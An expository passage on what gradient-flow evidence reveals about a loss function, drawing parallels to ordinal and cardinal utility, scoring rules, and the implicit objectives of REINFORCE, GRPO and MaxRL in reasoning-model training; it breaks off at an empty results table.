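The speed of gradient flow at a point is the length of the gradient, a single number rather than n components. For convex losses, knowing this speed at every point is enough to recover the loss up to a constant, even without the direction. Boulmezaoud, Cieutat and Daniilidis (2017), in *Gradient flows, second order gradient systems and convexity*, prove this for convex functions that have continuous second derivatives and are bounded below.

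Their proof looks at the acceleration of the flow. Differentiating dθ/dt = −∇L once more gives

d²θ/dt² = ∇(½‖∇L‖²)

The right-hand side depends only on the speeds. Many motions from the same starting point satisfy this equation, because the initial velocity can be anything. But if L is convex and has a lower bound, gradient flow is the only one whose velocity tends to zero along with the gradient of L. For L = ½x², for example, the equation is x″ = x, whose solutions are Aeᵗ + Be^(−t). The velocity tends to zero only when A = 0, which gives the gradient-flow solutions. Two convex losses with lower bounds and the same speeds therefore have the same flow, and hence the same gradient.

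Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García (2025), in *Determination of (unbounded) convex functions via Crandall-Pazy directions*, summarize a shorter argument that also covers convex functions with corners. In the smooth case it goes as follows. Along the gradient flow of L, the difference L − M changes at the rate

−‖∇L‖² + ∇M·∇L

The second term is at most ‖∇M‖‖∇L‖, which equals ‖∇L‖² because the two gradients have the same length, so L − M never rises along the flow of L. This flow takes both L and M down to their lowest values, because their gradients shrink to zero together. At any starting point, L − M is therefore at least the difference between the two lowest values. The same argument along the flow of M shows that L − M is also at most this difference, so it is the same everywhere.

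The lower bound is essential, because x and −x are both convex and have gradients of size 1 everywhere, yet they decrease in opposite directions. Daniilidis and colleagues distinguish such cases by the limiting velocity of gradient flow, which they show is the same for every path of a given convex function, wherever the path starts. It is −1 for x and 1 for −x. If two convex functions with locally Lipschitz gradients have the same speeds and the same limiting velocity, they differ only by a constant. Whether this holds for all convex functions with corners is still an open question.

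Convex functions with no lower bound occur in training. For a linear classifier, the logarithm of the exponential risk is convex, and it has no lower bound if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. The limiting velocity then points in the direction that maximizes the margin for weights of a given length.

### Speeds when the loss is not convex

Without convexity, speeds alone can leave even the number of minima undetermined. Take the two-basin loss L again and define N as

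- (x² − 1)² + y² for x ≤ 0
- 2 − (x² − 1)² + y² for x between 0 and 1
- 2 + (x² − 1)² + y² for x ≥ 1

The middle formula reverses the slope in the x direction without changing its size. The slope is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the pieces join without a corner. N has the same speeds as L at every point, but its only minimum is on the left. L's right-hand minimum is a critical point of N with a loss of 2, and N falls to the left of it.

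| Loss | Value at (−1, 0) | Value at (0, 0) | Value at (1, 0) | Same paths as L? | Same speeds as L? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| M | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes | no |
| N | 0 | 1 | 2 | no | yes |

*Determination of functions by metric slopes* (Daniilidis and Salas, 2021) gives a one-parameter example of the same kind and proves that knowing the values at the critical points removes the ambiguity. The theorem uses the slope, the fastest rate at which a function falls from a given point, which equals the gradient length for a differentiable function. Suppose two continuous functions have the same finite slope everywhere and differ by the same constant at all their critical points. If the settings at or below each level also form a compact set (in finite dimensions, a closed and bounded one), the functions differ by that constant everywhere.

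The proof uses a sequence of downhill jumps from any starting point to a critical point, where the two functions can be compared. The compactness condition guarantees that such a point exists. Without this condition, the result can fail. For example, arctan x and −arctan x are both bounded and have slopes of the same size at every point, but neither has a critical point. The exponential risk also fails the condition whenever enlarging the weights keeps lowering the risk. Daniilidis and colleagues note that later results drop compactness but require information about the values that the functions approach where the slope tends to zero.

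The speeds sometimes show that a loss is convex, which the paths could not do. Boulmezaoud, Daniilidis and Lê (2026), in *A convexity criterion via the De Giorgi slope*, prove that a continuous function with a lower bound is convex whenever its slope, raised to some power of at least 1, is convex. The squared speed for ½(x² + 4y²) is x² + 16y², which is convex. Any smooth loss with these speeds and a lower bound is therefore convex, and so equals ½(x² + 4y²) plus a constant. The saddle ½(x² − 4y²) has the same speeds but no lower bound.

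A convex loss can be recovered approximately from speeds that contain small errors. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy (2023), in *The slope robustly determines convex functions*, bound the error in the loss by a term that grows with the square root of the error in the speeds. Suppose that two convex losses are equal at the minimizers of the first, and that the speeds of the second exceed those of the first by at most 0.01 everywhere. At a point one unit from those minimizers, where the first loss is 1 above its minimum, the second loss exceeds the first by at most 0.21. In finite dimensions, they also prove a bound proportional to the error in the speeds, but its constant is of order n^(n/2+1) for n parameters. This expression equals a million for ten parameters, so the square-root bound, which does not depend on n, is often more useful.

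### What each kind of evidence leaves undetected

End points are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence because they show only which minimum each run reaches. Any change to the loss that leaves each starting point's end point unchanged is undetectable from them. The table assumes that the observer has the evidence for every starting point in a connected region and, except where noted, knows the learning rate.

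| Evidence | Further condition | Transformations left undetected |
|---|---|---|
| End points | None | Any change that sends every starting point to the same end point, including changes to the paths |
| Paths | Connected level sets, no critical points in the region | Increasing transformations, f(L) |
| Paths | Level sets in several pieces | Different increasing transformations in separate basins, if they join smoothly |
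| Timed paths | None | Adding a constant |
| Timed paths | Unknown learning rate | Positive affine transformations, aL + b |
| Speeds alone | Convex loss with a lower bound | Adding a constant |
| Speeds alone | Loss not known to be convex | Adding a constant, and changes that reverse or redirect the gradient without altering its length |
| Speeds and values at critical points | Compact sets of settings at or below each level | None, or adding a constant if the critical values are known only up to a constant |

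## The comparison with utility in expected-utility theory

Economists have long dealt with a similar problem, because many different utility functions describe the same preferences. Only positive affine transformations are allowed inside the average that defines expected utility, but any increasing transformation can be applied to the average as a whole. The same distinction applies to losses, so it is misleading to say that a loss allows any increasing transformation while a utility function allows only positive affine ones.

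### Ordinal utility

Early theories of consumer demand assumed that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, which makes sense only if satisfaction is measurable. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credit Irving Fisher with showing that the theory of market equilibrium needs only the directions of indifference, in which a small trade leaves the consumer neither better nor worse off. These correspond to directions along a level set of a loss.

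*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts the standard history, which credits Vilfredo Pareto with basing demand theory on rankings alone, and Hicks and Allen with helping to complete the work. A utility function u represents a person's ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. If f is strictly increasing, f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) in exactly the same cases, so f(u) represents the ranking equally well. Utility that is defined only up to such transformations is called ordinal.

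If someone prefers $1,000 to $500 and $500 to nothing, the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do their cubes, 1, 0.216 and 0. The transformation f doesn't even have to be continuous to preserve the ranking. Gradient flow requires more of f, because the flow can stall at a level where the derivative of f is zero, even if f preserves the ranking.

An ordinal scale does not determine whether the first $500 matters more to this person than the second. The first step is larger on the original scale (0.6 against 0.4) but smaller on the cubed scale (0.216 against 0.784). But some comparisons hold under every increasing transformation. The step from nothing to $1,000 is always larger than the step from nothing to $500, because it includes that step and the step from $500 to $1,000.

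Baccelli and Mongin divide the ordinalist position into three claims: utility functions merely represent preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices reveal only that ranking. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, as the philosopher Patrick Suppes did.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that ordinalism threatened the idea that rational people maximize this average, because utilities can't be averaged if they aren't numerical quantities. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's utilities. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar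 Morgenstern in 1944.

Their theorem concerns a person who ranks lotteries, including sure outcomes, which are lotteries with a single outcome of probability 1. It places three conditions on the ranking:

- Rationality: the person can compare any two lotteries, and if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
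- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.

The ranking meets these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) formalizes the proof for an archive of computer-checked mathematics.

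By the theorem's uniqueness clause, the expected values of u and another function v give the same ranking of lotteries exactly when v = au + b with a positive. Any such v preserves the ranking because its expected value is a times the expected utility, plus b.

For the other direction, Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that calibrates each outcome against lotteries. Suppose that u and v both work, and let B be the best outcome and W the worst, with B better than W. For any outcome x, define

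λ = (u(x) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))

This number lies between 0 and 1. A lottery that gives B with probability λ, and W otherwise, has expected utility λu(B) + (1 − λ)u(W), which equals u(x). The person is therefore indifferent between x and this lottery. Since v represents the same preferences through its expected value, it must also give them equal values:

v(x) = λv(B) + (1 − λ)v(W)

Substituting for λ gives

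v(x) = v(W) + [(v(B) − v(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))] · (u(x) − u(W))

The fraction in square brackets is positive and does not depend on x, so v is a positive affine transformation of u. If there is no best or worst outcome, any two outcomes of unequal value can take their place. For example, when x is better than both, we calibrate the better of the two against lotteries between x and the worse one.

The proof works because the person's preferences determine λ. If someone is indifferent between $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000 (otherwise nothing), then the utility of $500 must lie 60% of the way from the utility of $0 to the utility of $1,000. Only the utilities of these two end points remain free.

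Denti also proves that if two people both meet the three conditions, and the second finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B whenever the first does, then either their preferences are identical or the second person is indifferent between all lotteries. So one cannot turn only some of a person's strict preferences over lotteries into ties without violating the conditions, whereas with sure options, rounding the utilities does this and keeps the remaining preferences in order.

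### Inside and outside the expectation

The person in the earlier example has utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 for $0, $500 and $1,000. An even chance of $1,000 or nothing has expected utility 0.5, so the person prefers a sure $500. The table shows how several transformations affect this comparison.

| Transformation | Sure $500 | Even lottery | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.500 | Sure $500 |
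| 2u + 3 for each outcome | 4.200 | 4.000 | Sure $500 |
| Cube of each outcome's utility | 0.216 | 0.500 | Lottery |
| Exponential of each outcome's utility | 1.822 | 1.859 | Lottery |
| Cube of the expected utility | 0.216 | 0.125 | Sure $500 |
| Exponential of the expected utility | 1.822 | 1.649 | Sure $500 |

Cubing the expected utility changes its scale but not the person's preferences. Cubing the three utilities before averaging does change the preferences, and the person would then exchange a sure $500 for any chance of $1,000 above 21.6%.

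The theorem permits this second change because its three conditions concern a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation preserves a ranking. Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the cube and the exponential of expected utility represent the same preferences as expected utility itself. Positive affine transformations are special only because they preserve the expected-utility form.

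Baccelli and Mongin introduce the term *absolutely cardinal* for a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation whatever form the representation takes, and *relatively cardinal* for one that is unique in this sense only for a given form. The u of the theorem is relatively cardinal, because its uniqueness depends on writing the value of a lottery as an expected value.

One can also value a lottery by a weighted geometric mean. Let w = eᵘ, so that the three outcomes have the values 1, 1.822 and 2.718. The even lottery is then worth √(1 × 2.718), or 1.649, which is less than the 1.822 of the sure $500. The geometric mean of w is the exponential of expected utility, so it ranks all lotteries as before. But the transformations that preserve its form replace w with cwᵃ, where c and a are positive, instead of replacing u with au + b. Perplexity and cross-entropy are related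 in the same way, since perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities and cross-entropy is the arithmetic mean of their logarithms.

A loss assigns a number to each parameter setting, and its counterpart is expected utility, which assigns a number to each lottery. Applying any increasing transformation to either one preserves its ranking. The counterpart of u, the function inside the expectation, is the loss on a single training example. The simple contrast between losses and utilities therefore compares the wrong things, the full loss and u.

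According to Baccelli and Mongin, much of the post-war argument about the theorem arose because economists missed the distinction between absolute and relative cardinality. Some thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the measurable satisfaction of the early theories, while others thought the new utility was merely ordinal. The economist William Baumol wrote of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

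### What utility differences measure

The person's preference for a sure $500 means that

u(500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(0)

which one can rearrange as

u(500) − u(0) > u(1,000) − u(500)

Mongin and Pivato regard the second line as a restatement of the first, although it seems to show that the person cares more about the first $500 than the second. Baccelli and Mongin trace this argument to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. The theorem's conditions don't involve strength of preference, so without a further assumption the differences in u describe only attitudes to risk. Someone could value the two $500 steps equally and simply dislike gambling.

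The economist John Harsanyi wanted utility differences to mean more than this. His Aggregation Theorem of 1955 assumes that the three conditions are met by every member of a society and by a social observer, who ranks lotteries for society as a whole. The observer also follows the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if some people prefer A and nobody prefers B, the observer prefers A. The theorem shows that the observer's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

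The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". Its utilities come from choices between lotteries, and the proof does not show that they measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish this from a related point by John Weymark. Since the theory concerns only rankings, one may replace each person's utility function with a non-affine transform, and the observer's formula is then no longer a sum of the new individual utilities. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the core of the objection as a mismatch between an ordinal theory and a conclusion that requires cardinal utility.

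Suppose Ann and Bob face three possible outcomes, and each person's well-being is the square root of the utility we would infer from their choices between gambles.

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

An observer who adds Ann's and Bob's utilities with equal weights ranks sharing last, while a utilitarian who adds their well-being finds all three outcomes equally good. Yet each person's ranking of the outcomes is the same on both scales.

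Harsanyi dismissed the idea of a separate welfare scale as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Hilary Greaves defends him on different grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), arguing that "well-being" probably had no precise cardinal meaning before decision theory supplied one. She compares it to the phrase "twice as big" applied to cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Doubling the side multiplies the area by four and the volume by eight, and ordinary usage does not settle which measure is meant. Picking one makes the phrase precise without changing the subject. On her account, Harsanyi did the same for well-being by choosing the scale based on lotteries.

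Greaves's defence works only if "well-being" did not already refer to another scale, and she examines three candidates. The first counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and the second uses whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness. Both equate well-being with happiness, and neither guarantees that equal steps on the scale matter equally. The third adds up separate contributions from things such as health, education and housing, which requires a kind of independence between them that she finds implausible. She calls her conclusion tentative, and a reader who believes that pleasure has a definite intensity can still side with Sen.

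Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent scale of well-being. They start from a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. They assume that each person's well-being agrees with that person's ranking of sure outcomes, but not that it is an affine transformation of the person's utility. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the three conditions and the Pareto principle.

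The example of Ann and Bob shows how much this assumption rules out. The utilitarian with the square-root scale finds all three outcomes equally good. By independence, tossing a coin to decide who gets everything must be as good as sharing. But the coin toss gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, against 0.25 from sharing, so both prefer it. The Pareto principle requires the utilitarian to prefer it too, which contradicts the two being equally good.

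The general proof turns this conflict into an equation. Write zᵢ for person i's well-being and fᵢ for the increasing function that converts it into utility. Harsanyi's theorem makes the utilitarian's ranking a weighted sum of utilities, so some increasing f satisfies

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = a₁f₁(z₁) + … + aₙfₙ(zₙ)

If person 1's well-being rises by a fixed amount, the change on the right depends only on that person's level, and the change on the left depends only on the total. Since other people's levels can alter the total without altering person 1's level, the change cannot depend on either the total or person 1's level. Given continuity and diverse enough preferences, all the functions must therefore be affine. The lottery-based utilities then measure well-being, up to a choice of zero and unit for each person.

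This argument limits Sen's position without refuting it. Anyone who keeps the square-root scale must give up either expected-utility reasoning for society or the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences over lotteries, and some people have independent reasons to give up one of them. Greaves rejects the construction because it treats well-being as a definite quantity before preferences over lotteries have made it one. Even if the construction succeeds, the observer's weights may differ from person to person, whereas classical utilitarianism counts everyone equally.

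### Preference differences as the starting point

A different tradition avoids the detour through lotteries by taking comparisons of preference differences as basic. Pareto himself had noticed that a consumer might know whether moving from x to w gives more satisfaction than moving from z to y, but he considered such judgments too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934 with a faulty proof. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the mathematician Franz Alt then gave one of the first sound axiomatic treatments, using a relation between pairs of options. The resulting utility function satisfies

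w is preferred to x at least as strongly as y is to z exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

With enough options or suitable axioms, u is again unique up to positive affine transformation in this form. But it is still cardinal only relative to this form, since using eᵘ instead of u turns the differences into ratios. For the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1, the steps of 0.6 and 0.4 become ratios of 1.82 and 1.49, and the first step is still larger.

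Lange and his followers relied on introspection to compare preference differences, whereas Suppes wanted to infer these comparisons from choices. In a 1955 paper with Muriel Winet, he imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and must trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which exchange she values more. Suppes and Winet also suggested measuring how much money someone would pay, or how much work they would do, for each exchange.

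Baccelli and Mongin accept the trading method, with some reservations about forced trades that leave a person worse off. They reject two other methods that Suppes considered. His experiments with gambles are open to Luce and Raiffa's objection about risk. The experiments also required an event that people treated as exactly as likely as not. This was hard to find because subjects seemed to favour heads or tails, so Suppes and his colleagues eventually used a die with nonsense syllables on its faces.

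The other rejected method treats how often someone makes a choice as a sign of how strong the preference is. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, objected with the example of a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and also between the pony and a better bicycle, but never hesitates between the two bicycles. If frequencies measured differences in utility, the two small differences between the pony and each bicycle would have to add up to the large difference between the bicycles.

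One could also defend Harsanyi's interpretation by adding an axiom that links strength of preference to choices between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this question-begging because the axiom assumes almost exactly what Sen disputes. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) compares people by their rankings of preference intensities, without using cardinal utility.

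### Is speed like strength of preference?

The speed of gradient flow can be used to measure differences in loss if the observer knows how the learning rate varies and which coordinates the flow runs in. In this use, speed is analogous to strength of preference in economics. A path shows which way the parameters move, as a choice shows which option someone prefers, and the speed adds a number. But the analogy does not make speed a measure of how much better one parameter setting is than another.

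Speed is observable, and it removes most of the freedom that paths alone leave in choosing the objective. If the learning rate is constant but unknown, timed paths determine the objective up to a positive affine transformation, as comparisons of preference differences do for utility. Integrating the squared speed over time also shows how the drop in loss over one part of a run compares with the drop over another.

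For the earlier loss L = ½(x² + 4y²), a run from (1, 1) to the minimum reduces the loss by 2.37 before x reaches 0.5 and by 0.13 afterwards, a ratio of about 18. Replacing L with L² leaves the path unchanged but raises the ratio to about 353.

However, speed is defined at a single point, while strength of preference compares two options. Parameters can move quickly down a short, steep slope while the objective improves very little. The closer economic counterpart of speed is therefore marginal utility, the rate at which utility changes as a person receives more of a good.

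The dependence on the learning rate is a more serious difficulty. Transforming the loss has the same effect as changing the learning-rate schedule, so an observer who does not know the schedule cannot tell L from L², or from any other increasing transformation of L with a positive derivative. Suppes faced a similar problem with gambles, since he could not infer utilities without an event of known subjective probability. But the person running the training chooses the learning rate, and it carries no information about the objective.

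Speed also depends on the units of the parameters. Measuring both x and y in units half as large doubles all the coordinates but changes neither the models nor their losses. Gradient flow in the new coordinates follows the same path through the models at a quarter of the speed, because each derivative is half as large and each unit of movement covers half the distance. Changing the unit for y alone also changes the path. With Y = 2y, the loss becomes ½(x² + Y²), and the flow from the same starting model follows the line y = x instead of the curve y = x⁴. By contrast, someone who prefers one swap of groceries to another still prefers it if the labels give the weights in kilograms instead of grams.

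## Averages over examples: where the transformation is applied matters

A training loss is usually an average over many examples, so, as with expected utility, it matters whether we apply an increasing function before or after averaging. A whole-loss transformation applies the function to the average and preserves the path of gradient flow. A per-example transformation applies it to each example's loss before averaging, which usually changes both the path and the minimum.

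### The mean and the median

Suppose that three training examples have the targets 0, 0 and 3, and that the model predicts the same number c for all of them. The mean squared error is

(2c² + (3 − c)²) / 3

Its minimum is at c = 1, the mean of the targets. The square root of this average has its minimum at the same place. But taking the root of each squared error before averaging gives the mean absolute error,

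(2|c| + |3 − c|) / 3

and its minimum is at c = 0, the median of the targets.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Root of the mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| c = 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.33 |

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i and L the average loss. Transforming L multiplies the average gradient by the single number f′(L), whereas transforming each ℓᵢ multiplies each example's gradient by its own factor, f′(ℓᵢ), before averaging. At c = 1 the derivatives of the three squared errors are 2, 2 and −4, which cancel. Taking the square root of each squared error multiplies these derivatives by ½, ½ and ¼, giving 1, 1 and −1, so c moves down towards 0. In general, a concave function such as the root reduces the influence of examples with large losses, and a convex function increases it.

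Cross-entropy and perplexity are equivalent only if the exponential is applied after averaging. Take the text "red red red red blue" and a model that always assigns probability p to red and 1 − p to blue. Cross-entropy and perplexity are both lowest at p = 0.8, the frequency of red in the text. Exponentiating the loss on each word before averaging gives the average inverse probability, 0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is lowest at p = ⅔.

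### Per-example changes that do no harm

Suppose each example's loss ℓᵢ is replaced with aℓᵢ + bᵢ, where the factor a is positive and the same for all examples but the constant bᵢ may differ. The path and the location of the minimum stay the same for any weights qᵢ that add up to 1, because the new weighted loss is a times the old one plus a constant.

Multiplying each example's loss by its own factor can change the best prediction, because it reweights the data. For example, multiplying only the third squared error by 4 moves the best prediction from 1 to 2.

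No other change preserves the paths under every weighting, provided that the examples' gradients are not parallel. Suppose that new losses mᵢ give the same paths as the ℓᵢ under all weightings. Putting all the weight on one example shows that ∇mᵢ = λᵢ∇ℓᵢ, with λᵢ positive. At any point where ∇ℓ₁ and ∇ℓ₂ are not parallel, every mixture of examples 1 and 2 keeps its direction only if λ₁ = λ₂. Near such a point, m₁ is a function of ℓ₁, so this common factor is constant along the level sets of ℓ₁, and by the same argument along those of ℓ₂. Moving along both families of level sets can reach every nearby point, so the factor is constant.

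Statisticians use the same criterion to compare scoring rules, which assign a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score, the loss behind cross-entropy, is proper. The inverse probability is not proper, because someone who believes red has a probability of 0.8 gets the best expected score by reporting ⅔.

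*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines two rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome. This term corresponds to bᵢ. If the multiple is 1, the rules are strongly equivalent. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) uses "equivalent" only for this narrower case, in which a forecaster who reports the wrong distribution also loses the same amount under both rules. Fitting a model by optimizing its average score gives the same result under all equivalent rules, as *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013) points out.

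A risk-averse forecaster in effect applies a concave function to each possible payment before averaging, and few payment rules remain proper under every such per-example transformation. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that, for an event that either happens or doesn't, only two kinds of rule remain proper at every degree of risk aversion, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Either the payments ignore the forecast, or they take two levels and depend only on whether the forecast is above or below one half. Such rules can elicit at most whether the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not.

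### Transforming the mean of each minibatch

Stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of examples at each step, so writing f(loss) in the training code applies f to the mean loss of each minibatch. With one example per batch, this is a per-example transformation, and with all the data in one batch, it is a whole-loss transformation.

Training on the root of each batch's mean squared error gives a result between the two cases above. Suppose that each batch contains two of the three examples, chosen at random. The batch with targets 0 and 0 has loss |c|, and each of the two batches that include the 3 has loss √((c² + (3 − c)²)/2). The average of the three losses is smallest at c = (3 − √3)/2, or about 0.63.

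Every batch's gradient keeps its direction and changes only in length. But the lengths change by different factors, so the average gradient does not keep its direction. For batches of n independently drawn examples, a second-order expansion shows that the average objective is approximately

f(L) + f″(L) · V / (2n)

where V is the variance of the loss across examples. The extra term shrinks as the batches grow. It is negative for the square root, so training then slightly favours parameters that leave the losses uneven. This is a change in the average update, separate from the effects of random noise in individual updates. One could avoid it by multiplying every batch gradient by the same factor f′(L), computed from the loss on the full data set.

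### What reinforcement learning maximizes when answers are right or wrong

Per-example transformations are built into the methods that developers use to train language models to reason. These methods give the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and sample several answers. A checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the update then makes some of the sampled answers more likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods of this kind maximize

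J = average over prompts of h(p)

where p is the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly and h is an increasing function. The methods differ in h, which acts on each prompt separately.

To derive h, write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, so that p is the sum of π(y) over the correct answers. Every method moves the parameters along a weighted sum of the gradients ∇log π(y) for the sampled answers. The derivations all use the identity

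π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Its average update is the sum of π(y)∇log π(y) over the correct answers. Since π(y)∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), this sum equals ∇p, so h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the correct ones. Among correct answers, y turns up with probability π(y)/p, so the average update is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. This is exact if the method keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers. If it draws M answers and skips the prompt when all of them are wrong, the average update is

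[1 − (1 − p)ᴹ] / p · ∇p

With M = 1 this is REINFORCE, and as M grows it approaches the logarithm.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Right-or-wrong rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). In an idealized version with these exact values, the subtraction has no effect on the average update, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over all answers. The division leaves

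∇p / √(p(1 − p))

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Real GRPO estimates the mean and standard deviation from M answers and adds a small constant ε to the denominator. Davis and Recht show that the resulting function approaches the arcsine form when M is large and ε small, and moves towards h(p) = p as ε increases.

The derivative h′(p) is the weight a method gives to a prompt. The last column of the table gives the corresponding weight for a fixed sample of 16 answers, assuming ε is negligible.

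| Method | h(p) | h′(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 15 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | about 10 | 2 | 3.7 |

REINFORCE gives a prompt with a 1% success rate the same weight as one with a 50% success rate. Idealized GRPO gives it 5 times as much weight, and the logarithm gives it 50 times as much. GRPO's weight also rises as the success rate approaches 100%, so it emphasizes very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

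Algorithm designers usually justify such weights as reducing noise in the updates, but the weights also determine the objective. Davis and Recht prove this for every rule in which an answer's weight depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other sampled answers are correct. They also show how to find weights that approximate a given smooth h. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

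### Does the choice of h matter?

Davis and Recht "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity." With a single prompt, all choices of h pose the same problem, because h then acts on the whole objective. With many prompts, a model flexible enough to answer every one perfectly maximizes the objective by doing so, whatever h is. They compare arguments over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguments over log loss and hinge loss, two standard losses for classifiers. The two losses give comparable classifiers when data are plentiful, and which one works better varies from task to task. But Davis and Recht accept that h may affect the course of training, and that its practical effects are hard to guess when there are several prompts.

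The objectives have different optima when a model can't answer every prompt correctly. Suppose a model has to divide a fixed capacity between two prompts. If it devotes a share u to the easier one, it succeeds with probability 0.9u on that prompt and 0.3(1 − u) on the harder one.

| Objective | Best share u | Success on easier prompt | Success on harder prompt | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
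| p | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| log p | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Taking the logarithm of the average success rate, by contrast, would still select u = 1.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for the logarithm. Its starting point is the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k sampled answers are all wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The proposed method, MaxRL, draws N answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the correct ones, which is the fixed-sample form of rejection sampling. This keeps the first N terms. The version used in practice also subtracts an average to reduce noise, and keeps N − 1 terms. Drawing more answers therefore changes the objective and makes its gradient less noisy, much as enlarging a minibatch does when f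 acts on each batch's mean. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the weight is 1 with one answer, 15 with 16 and 72 with 128. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this idea to a wider family of finite-sample objectives between expected reward and the logarithm.

The experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a less noisy version of REINFORCE that still has h(p) = p. In image classification, where one can compute log p exactly, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training once it drew enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate. Another experiment trained a network of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes for 9,000 steps. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

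With limited data, MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear. A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes over the same data. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. The largest experiment trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at answering correctly on the first attempt. Given a perfect checker, it also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to find a correct answer as often.

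*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separately compares weighting rules on models of the same two sizes, with 8 answers per prompt and everything else unchanged. Its own method, also called CurveRL, weights each prompt according to how its success rate ranks among those of recent prompts. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

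| Training | Pass@1, 1.7B model | Pass@64, 1.7B model | Pass@1, 4B model | Pass@64, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
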